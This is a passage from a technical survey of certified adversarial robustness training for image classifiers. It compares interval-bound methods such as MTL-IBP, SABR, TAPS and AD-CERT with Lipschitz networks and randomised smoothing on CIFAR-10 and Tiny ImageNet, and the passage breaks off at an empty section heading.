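| 1 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

MTL-IBP now matches the true loss at α ≈ 0.30, CC-IBP at 0.33 and Exp-IBP at 0.35.

With a perfect attack, α = 0 would give the best approximation of the worst-case loss, but it would be a poor choice for training. Like the clean loss, the attack loss does not change with the weight a that controls how loose the bounds are, so only the interval term lowers a. The mixture therefore serves two purposes, estimating the worst-case loss and making the network easier to verify, and the best α for one may not be the best for the other.

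### What the attack contributes

De Palma and colleagues tested the effect of the attack by removing it from MTL-IBP, so that the clean loss replaces the attack loss in the mixture. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with training times on one GPU.

| Radius | Image used for the second loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | unperturbed | 81.22% | 36.09% | 2.6 hours |
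| 2/255 | one-step attack | 79.70% | 62.67% | 3.0 hours |
| 2/255 | eight-step PGD | 80.11% | 63.24% | 4.9 hours |
| 8/255 | unperturbed | 55.62% | 33.62% | 4.0 hours |
| 8/255 | one-step attack | 53.35% | 35.44% | 4.7 hours |
| 8/255 | eight-step PGD | 53.30% | 35.19% | 7.9 hours |

At 2/255, the attack raises certified accuracy by more than 26 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. A single attack step achieves nearly all of the certified gain. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the interval loss had a weight of only 0.01 in the run without an attack. This is more than the 0.004 used with the attack, but far less than a clean-loss mixture seems to need. The retuned IBP network that ended at κ = 0.89 was trained with a final interval-loss weight of 0.11 and reached 54.29% certified accuracy at this radius.

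For the 2/255 setting, the attack also searched a box of radius 4.2/255, while the interval bounds covered only 2/255. De Palma and colleagues did this to give the attack more influence. As a result, the attack loss is no longer strictly a lower bound on the true worst-case loss at 2/255.

### Small weights and strong verifiers

The best α depends heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues chose 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. As they raised α, clean accuracy fell steadily and IBP generally certified more images. Certified accuracy under a complete verifier often rose at first and then fell. At 2/255, Exp-IBP was the most sensitive of the three to α, with good results only in a narrow range around 0.1.

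At the same α, the IBP bound can affect the MTL-IBP loss much more than the CC-IBP loss. If a two-class network has a margin of 5 at the attacked image and an IBP bound of −3, then at α = 0.01 the slope of the MTL-IBP loss with respect to the bound has magnitude 0.0095. For CC-IBP it is 0.00007, about 130 times smaller, because the large margin under attack makes the combined loss almost flat. This is consistent with CC-IBP needing a larger α than MTL-IBP at 2/255 (0.01 instead of 0.004).

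IBP cannot verify networks trained with such small weights. The next table gives the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks under three verifiers. The second uses the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and the third is a complete verifier with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Test | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
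| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |

At a radius of 2/255, training with the interval loss produced a network that interval bounds could not certify on any input. The loss still made the network tractable for branch and bound, which networks trained on attacks alone rarely are.

### SABR: a small box around the attack point

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, reaches the middle ground by shrinking the box instead of averaging two losses. Let τ be the half-width of the small box as a fraction of ε. Each training step works as follows:

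1. Run PGD over the full box to find a point with a high loss.
2. If any coordinate of that point is within τε of the edge of the full box, move it inwards to that distance, so that the small box will fit inside.
3. Put a box of half-width τε around the result, propagate it with IBP and compute the interval loss.

SABR is attack training at τ = 0 and IBP at τ = 1. De Palma and colleagues proved that it is expressive, with τ in the role of α.

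With τ = 1/2 in the worked network at ε = 0.2, the attack finds x1 = 0.8, and step 2 moves it to 0.9, where the margin is 0.3. IBP subtracts four times the half-width of 0.1, so the bound is −0.1 and the loss is 0.744. For any τ, the bound is 0.1 − 0.4τ, the same as CC-IBP gives at α = τ with the perfect attack. The two methods differ once units become unstable, because shrinking the box can then reduce the slack more than proportionally.

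Where the small box lies matters a great deal. Müller and colleagues compared several positions at τ = 0.05 on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at radius 2/255:

| Centre of the small box | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| One-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| PGD, box kept inside | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD, box allowed to stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |

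A small box around the original image fails in much the same way as MTL-IBP without an attack.

In a separate ablation, Müller and colleagues varied τ from 0.0125 to 1. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the box shrank. At τ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. With smaller boxes, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the share certified by a complete verifier first rose and then fell. They chose τ = 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255.

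The complete verifier can probably handle SABR-trained networks because few of their ReLUs are unstable. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, 3.7% of the units were unstable after SABR training, compared with 1.2% after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training. SABR also left 36% of the units active on unperturbed images, nearly as many as PGD training and ten percentage points more than IBP, so it preserves more of the network's capacity than IBP does.

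De Palma and colleagues trained SABR and their own methods in one setup, which shows the effect of the control parameter in numbers:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | α or τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% |
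| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69% | 63.33% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

The choice of coefficient affects the results more than the choice of method. On Tiny ImageNet, Müller and colleagues used τ = 0.4 and reached 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy. Using the same method, De Palma and colleagues cut τ to 0.01, penalised large weights 50 times more heavily, and reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy.

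### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), which splits the network into a feature extractor followed by a classifier. IBP carries the full input box through the extractor and produces a box of hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the values that maximize the classifier's loss. The box is too large, which overstates the worst-case loss, but PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which understates the loss, so the two errors partly cancel.

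The attack runs once for each wrong class, and the loss uses the worst margin found for each. A single attack on the overall loss is less stable, and it made training collapse on MNIST at radius 0.3 when the classifier had only one ReLU layer.

The extractor can only learn from the attack if gradients pass from the attack point back to the bounds of the hidden intervals. PGD does not define such gradients, so Mao and colleagues supply them with a rule they call the gradient connector. A coordinate at the lower end of its interval passes its full gradient to the lower bound. The fraction passed falls linearly to zero at the midpoint, so a coordinate a quarter of the way up passes half. The rule for the upper bound is symmetric. COLT, an earlier method with a similar split, had no such connector, so it had to train the network in stages and needed almost two days for four layers.

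One of the two controls in TAPS is the position of the split. With no ReLU layer in the classifier, TAPS is the same as IBP. On MNIST at radius 0.3, increasing the number of ReLU layers in the classifier from one to three and then six raised clean accuracy from 97.94% to 98.63% and 98.88%, but lowered certified accuracy from 93.62% to 93.03% and 92.70%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a larger classifier improved both accuracies up to quite large sizes, provided a complete verifier did the certification. At 8/255, one ReLU layer gave the highest certified accuracy.

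The other control sets how much the TAPS gradient counts. Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the interval loss, so that an image contributes little if either loss is small, and then weight the two parts of the gradient. These are the results on MNIST at radius 0.3:

| Weight of the TAPS gradient | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss alone | 97.6% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
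| 1 | 97.86% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 97.94% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 17.50% | 817 s |

Verification of the last two networks covered only as much of the test set as could be checked in two days, but the network trained on the TAPS loss alone still had 94.5% accuracy under attack. It resists attacks about as well as the others, but the verifier can rarely prove its robustness.

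STAPS combines the two ideas by sending SABR's small box through the extractor. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 75.09% to 79.76% and certified accuracy from 61.56% to 62.98%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about three points and certified accuracy fell by half a point.

### Whether a closer estimate trains better networks

Müller et al. and Mao et al. both attribute their results to a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss. On a small network where a solver could compute the exact value, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS cut it by another factor of five. Yet TAPS had lower clean and certified accuracy than SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

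De Palma and colleagues tested the explanation. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR at five coefficients each. They used a bound from 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class in place of the exact loss. For each method, they compared the coefficient whose training loss came closest to this bound with the one that gave the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss. The pairs in the table above are these coefficients, except for MTL-IBP at 8/255, where both criteria gave 0.3.

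At 2/255, the smaller coefficient gave the closest estimate, but the larger one certified more images with all three methods. The training losses that worked better at this radius were above the branch-and-bound value, which is itself an upper bound, so they must have overstated the true loss. The evidence at 8/255 is weaker, because the closest estimate gave slightly higher certified accuracy. It did worse only on the sum of clean and certified accuracy, since its clean accuracy was two to five points lower.

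SABR's results at 2/255 raise a further doubt about the explanation, because SABR performed well even though its small box could lie well outside the box being certified. In this experiment, the small box was placed around an attack point found within the larger radius of 4.2/255.

### The ramp-up remains

These methods dropped the schedule for the mixing coefficient but kept the one for the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues trained for one epoch on the clean loss and then raised the radius over 80 epochs, using Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties. SABR used the same schedule and held τ constant, so its small box grew in proportion to the full one.

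A small α might make the ramp-up less necessary. In the untrained MNIST network described earlier, the interval loss at full radius was at least 150. A weight of 0.004 would reduce its contribution to about 0.6, while a weight of 0.5 would reduce it only to 75. De Palma and colleagues' ablations vary the attack, its step size and α, but not the ramp-up, so they do not test this. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the ramp-up, the coefficient and the attack radius.

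### Learning the attack term from a teacher

In 2026 Melis and colleagues replaced the attack loss with a comparison to a second network. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher on attacks and freezes it. A student with the same architecture then minimises

L = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · KL( teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The attack targets the student, so the student learns to give the same probabilities under attack as the teacher gives on clean inputs.

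The ordinary attack loss keeps falling however far the correct class pulls ahead, whereas the distillation term is lowest at a finite margin. If a teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and a larger one raises the term again. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

The teachers were accurate but, like other networks trained on attacks alone, practically impossible to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. The student had 79.21% and 68.39%, and its certified accuracy was 65.08%. At 8/255, the drop in clean accuracy was much larger, from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69% for the student, and the student's certified accuracy was 35.84%.

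AD-CERT's gain over MTL-IBP with ordinary labels is modest. In the same software library, MTL-IBP had certified 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT raised certified accuracy from 27.73% to 28.19% and clean accuracy from 35.97% to 40.06%. α works as it does in the other mixtures. Lowering it on Tiny ImageNet raised clean accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose to a peak and then collapsed.

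Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. But those settings were tuned for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's original paper reported 64.60%, so most of the 5.4-point gap may come from the setup.

The distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss. Its results suggest that having a coefficient to trade attack resistance against verifiability matters more than satisfying the exact inequalities in the definition.

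### Interval bounds for resisting attacks

Interval bounds may also help when nobody needs a certificate. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) studies catastrophic overfitting, a failure of training on one-step attacks in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%. Training on multi-step attacks is less prone to this failure but takes more computation.

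They first measured the interval loss of CIFAR-10 networks trained only on attacks. Training with more attack steps lowered the interval loss. As the radius grew, the interval loss fell for networks trained with 5 or 10 PGD steps but rose for those trained with a noisy one-step attack. They link this to local linearity, because multi-step training makes a network behave more like a linear function inside the box. One gradient step finds the worst point of a linear function, as it did in the worked network, so a one-step attack is less likely to fail on a more linear network.

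When tuned for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings while using only one-step attacks. In some of these settings, it matched or beat training with 5 PGD steps. It did relatively better on shallower networks and with longer training. For large radii on CIFAR-10, pure IBP beat training with 10 PGD steps. This is an exception, limited to those settings, to the usual finding that certified training reduces resistance to attacks.

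De Palma and colleagues also introduced ForwAbs, a penalty that imitates the interval loss using the compute of one network evaluation, about half that of an IBP pass. Like the expressive losses, it prevented catastrophic overfitting and improved robustness when added to one-step attack training, but with much less overhead.

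## How the certificates compare with those of other methods

In 2018 the main alternative to IBP training was CAP, the linear relaxation method of Wong and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% for IBP, compared with a published 78.22% for CAP. At 2/255 CAP had the lower error, 46.11% compared with 49.98% for IBP.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the bound. CAP needed too much computation to train the large network that gave IBP its best results, and IBP's figure at 8/255 depended on an additional PGD loss. CAP's advantage at 2/255 disappeared when Gowal and colleagues trained a network with CAP themselves, which had an error of 49.96%, almost the same as IBP's. On MNIST, where they also trained networks with both methods, IBP's lead grew with the radius. Its error was 2.23% against CAP's 3.01% at radius 0.1, and 8.05%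 against 26.92% at 0.3.

### A common setup for all methods

Later papers often copied the scores of competing methods from earlier publications, even when the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. For their 2024 benchmark, CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one software library, used each to train the same seven-layer network, tuned the settings by grid search and checked every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier.

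They also corrected two faults in how existing code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part by its own statistics. Others used one set of statistics for the attack and another for the clean loss, so the two losses came from slightly different networks.

In the common setup, almost every method improved on its published certified accuracy, and the older methods often gained the most. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP's certified error fell from 6.90% to 6.20%, while the best certified error among newer methods fell from 6.38% to 6.05%. This reduced the newer methods' lead from 0.52 points to 0.15.

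CTBENCH still represents each method by a single network per test, usually one tuned for high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the result of comparing two networks depends on how much clean accuracy each one gives up.

### Pareto fronts

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one retuned IBP network has 71.40% clean and 55.54% certified accuracy, and another has 69.18% and 55.99%. Neither dominates the other, and both are on IBP's Pareto front. Both dominate the IBP network that Shi and colleagues published in 2021, which had 66.84% and 52.85%.

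Kaulen and colleagues searched for the front of each method on each test with three runs of 100 trials. A run works like this:

1. Train networks with ten random configurations. Measure the clean accuracy of each and estimate its certified accuracy with quick incomplete verifiers.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each of the two accuracies. This is a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty.
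3. Use the models to find the configuration with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, which is the area of the region that the front dominates.
4. Train that configuration, add its result to the data, and repeat from step 2 until the run has used its 100 trials.

They then merged the fronts of the three runs, dropped near-duplicates and verified the remaining networks with αβ-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. αβ-CROWN is a complete branch-and-bound verifier. It tightens each bound by adjusting the slopes of CROWN's lower lines (the α), and it accounts for the units it has already split with a second set of adjustable numbers (the β).

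The next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues chose one network from each front that compares favourably with the earlier paper and another that compares favourably with CTBENCH.

| Test | Method | Earlier paper | Retuned, first pick | CTBENCH | Retuned, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
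| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
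| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
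| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 8/255, all four methods certify about 34% to 35% of the images. The newer methods' remaining advantage was in clean accuracy, and retuning removed most of it. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was 5.8 points higher than IBP's at nearly the same certified accuracy. Among the retuned networks, the comparable pair (54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, against 52.59% and 35.09%) differs by 1.6 points in clean accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four fronts, every method contributed networks to the merged front. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best networks at the high end of clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP did at the high end of certified accuracy.

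At 2/255, IBP still trails SABR and MTL-IBP after retuning. Its highest certified accuracy is 55.99% in both CTBENCH and the 2026 search, while SABR and MTL-IBP reach 64% to 65%. Only these two methods appear on the merged fronts for this test and for Tiny ImageNet. SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy.

Two of the larger gains in the table need qualification. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without the loss fusion shortcut that CTBENCH uses, so its 3.8-point gain in certified accuracy over CTBENCH at 2/255 comes partly from a change of method. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR rises from about 20% to 28.86%, but De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with SABR in 2023 by shrinking its box.

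On MNIST at radius 0.3, plain IBP with retuned settings certified 94.00% of the images. Melis and colleagues report 93.98% for AD-CERT, their 2026 distillation method. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this test and advise caution about small reported improvements.

### How far to trust the scores

Small differences in these tables mean little. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen configurations with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they count only larger differences as significant. The search trained just one network per trial, so with 300 trials, some configurations were bound to reach the front by luck, and some dropped off it after retraining.

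Like most earlier work, the main search chose its settings by their results on the test images, which makes the scores too optimistic. To see how much this mattered, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images as a validation set and used the test images only for the final evaluation. The test-tuned fronts dominated the validation-tuned ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. But if the validation-tuned networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, part of the drop would come from having less data.

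Other choices may have lowered the scores. The search used batches of 512 images to fully use the graphics cards, although preliminary runs had shown that large batches hurt certified training. It also ranked configurations by the quick estimate of certified accuracy. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front, the rank correlation between this estimate and the final αβ-CROWN result was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, so the search at 2/255 may have discarded networks that would have scored well under αβ-CROWN.

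Varying a single hyperparameter can come close to matching the full search. Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma's published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, the weight of the interval loss, over 20 values. Under CROWN bounds, the resulting front was competitive with that of the full search at both CIFAR-10 radii, although the full search found some better networks at 2/255. The simpler search needs starting settings that are already well tuned.

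Much of the verification time was unnecessary for comparing methods. The shorter limit of 100 seconds saved about 1,100 hours for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and cut SABR's total from 1,585 hours to 227. Certified accuracies fell somewhat because verification timed out on more images, but mostly the same configurations remained on the front. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time. Reducing the number of trials did more harm than shortening the limit. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that the field aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

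### Why the gap depends on the radius

SABR and MTL-IBP both include IBP as a limiting case, and their tuned settings are closer to it at larger radii. In the 2026 configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP gives the interval loss a weight of 0.001 to 0.002, and SABR's box is 1% to 3% as wide as the full perturbation box. At 8/255, the weight is 0.2 to 0.5 and the box is 31% to 50% as wide. The methods are therefore more alike at 8/255, which partly explains their similar results there.

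The search capped both parameters at 0.5. At 8/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy uses that maximum, while Müller and colleagues used 0.7. The cap may explain why the retuned SABR reached 34.96%, below the 35.34% in CTBENCH.

Mao and colleagues' measurements of certified accuracy and interval-bound tightness fit this account. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser interval bounds always had higher certified accuracy. At the large radii, all the networks had much tighter bounds, and there was no clear relationship between tightness and certified accuracy. Branch and bound can make up for loose intervals when the box is small and few units are unstable. In a large box it has more cases to split, so training has to make the bounds tighter.

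The methods also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six certified MNIST networks and found that, at radius 0.3, none could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been about zero. Some images are evidently hard for the whole family of methods, which limits the gain from switching between them.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm

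Another approach is to build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly, whatever its weights are. Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced the ℓ∞-distance network in 2021. In place of a weighted sum, each unit computes

max_i |x_i − w_i| + b,

the largest difference between an input and the corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input moves by more than ε, no difference changes by more than ε, so the output cannot either. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and b = 0, the output is 0.8, and at ε = 0.1 it stays between 0.7 and 0.9.

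However many such layers the network has, each logit moves by at most ε, so the margin between two logits shrinks by at most 2ε. A single forward pass is therefore enough to certify any image with a margin above 2ε. SortNet (2022) generalises the distance unit by sorting the absolute differences by size and taking a weighted sum, with weights whose magnitudes add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the original unit.

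These networks certify in the same norm as IBP, so their scores are comparable at equal radii. The table compares the SortNet figures listed by Melis and colleagues with the strongest recent results for ReLU networks, again as clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The retuned rows show the network with the highest certified accuracy in each case.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
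|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| SABR, retuned | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, but it leads retuned MTL-IBP by 0.47 points, which is within the noise that Kaulen and colleagues measured. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT. AD-CERT led on all five tests when Melis and colleagues compared it with the CTBENCH scores. Neither AD-CERT nor CC-DIST, the other distillation method, has been tuned with the 2026 search, so both might improve if they were.

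SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 shows that the plateau at about 35% is not a limit of the task. The highest accuracy under attack among CTBENCH's certified networks at this radius is 36.11%. Even a perfect verifier could not certify a higher accuracy for those networks, so the difference lies in the networks themselves.

At 2/255, however, SortNet is about 8 points behind the best ReLU networks and close to plain IBP, possibly because its built-in limit on sensitivity restricts the network equally at every radius. SABR and MTL-IBP can relax their constraints when the radius is small and leave more of the proof to the verifier.

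Networks trained for certification are still less accurate than networks trained on attacks alone. At 8/255, the best attack-trained network in CTBENCH had 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack, while MTL-IBP had 54.28% and 36.02%.

### Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm

Most networks with bounded sensitivity use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change to the image. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than K·r. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the certificate in terms of this constant and the margin m between the top logit and the runner-up. In the ℓ2 norm, two logits can approach each other by at most √2·K·r when the input moves by r, so the prediction cannot change within a radius of m/(√2·K). In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe how this gives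 a certificate with the computation of one forward pass.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it can be far too large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem, because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so each have a constant of exactly 1. In the ten-layer example from the section on computing interval bounds, each layer rotates the input by an eighth of a turn and stretches it by √2. The product of the ten constants is 32, which is the true factor by which the network stretches distances, while IBP multiplied the half-widths by 1,024.

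Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million weights. Their method updates each matrix by a small rotation, which a few matrix products approximate well, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. They also replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features, after proving that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1.

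Certified accuracies in different norms should not be ranked together, because the certificates cover regions of different shapes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes both kinds in a table of CIFAR-10 results. BRONet-L, a Lipschitz network, has 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while SABR has 79.5% clean accuracy and 62.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

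An ℓ2 certificate can be converted into an ℓ∞ certificate, and vice versa, but the converted guarantee is much weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255. BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of the images at 108/255, so its ℓ2 certificates cover the whole box for at most 42.5% of them. The largest ℓ2 ball inside SABR's box has radius 2/255, one eighteenth of the radius at which BRONet-L certifies 70.6%. BRONet-L classifies 68.8% of the images correctly under ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, so it may be much more robust in that norm than the converted certificate can prove.

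### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius for normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ:

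r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower confidence limit on the share of votes for the leading class, p_B an upper confidence limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32 in the ℓ2 norm.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.001, at most ten of 10,000 certificates will be wrong on average. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to a single run of the underlying network.

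Smoothing works with almost any architecture. Its runs of the network on noisy inputs are independent, so many graphics cards can share them, and none needs more memory than the network itself. But one certificate can take very many runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses 100,000 noisy samples in its ℓ∞ experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and describes the certified radii in that norm as inherently small.

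An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.2/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values. Adding more noise increases the certified radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

| Method | Norm | Guarantee | Cost of one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training, checked with IBP | ℓ∞ | certain | about two forward passes |
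| SABR or MTL-IBP, checked with αβ-CROWN | ℓ∞ | certain | about 50 seconds on average (CIFAR-10, 2/255) |
| ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet | ℓ∞ | certain | one forward pass |
| Orthogonal Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | certain | one forward pass |
| Randomised smoothing | usually ℓ2 | holds with a chosen probability | up to 100,000 forward passes |

Cullen and colleagues describe interval methods as demanding in time and memory, which is truer of linear relaxations and branch and bound than of IBP. They also note that the different families are rarely compared. The annual verification competition controls for hardware and running time, but it covers only bound-propagation methods, not smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

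### Larger images and networks

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 8 million weights and 1.8 million hidden units on their reduced ImageNet. They computed its verified error of 93.87% at radius 1/255 with IBP alone, because a complete solver was too slow. A better verifier could have lowered that figure by at most 2.99 percentage points, since the network misclassified 90.88% of the images under PGD attack.

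The largest dataset in CTBENCH, the 2026 search and AD-CERT is Tiny ImageNet, which has the same image size but 200 classes instead of 1,000. The highest certified accuracy on it, 30.67%, is five times the 6.13% reported in 2018 at the same radius, but distinguishing 200 classes is a much easier task. Computing time is an obstacle to using larger datasets. The 300 MTL-IBP trials on Tiny ImageNet took 1,577 hours on current graphics cards, more than five hours per network, and plain IBP took about half as long.

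Hu and colleagues trained much larger Lipschitz networks, with one to two billion weights, on ImageNet and found that accuracy kept improving with size. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. A radius of 1 allows one colour value of one pixel to change from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, it allows a change of about 0.7/255 per value, so a certificate at this radius does not cover every change that an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 covers.

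### Certificates and security

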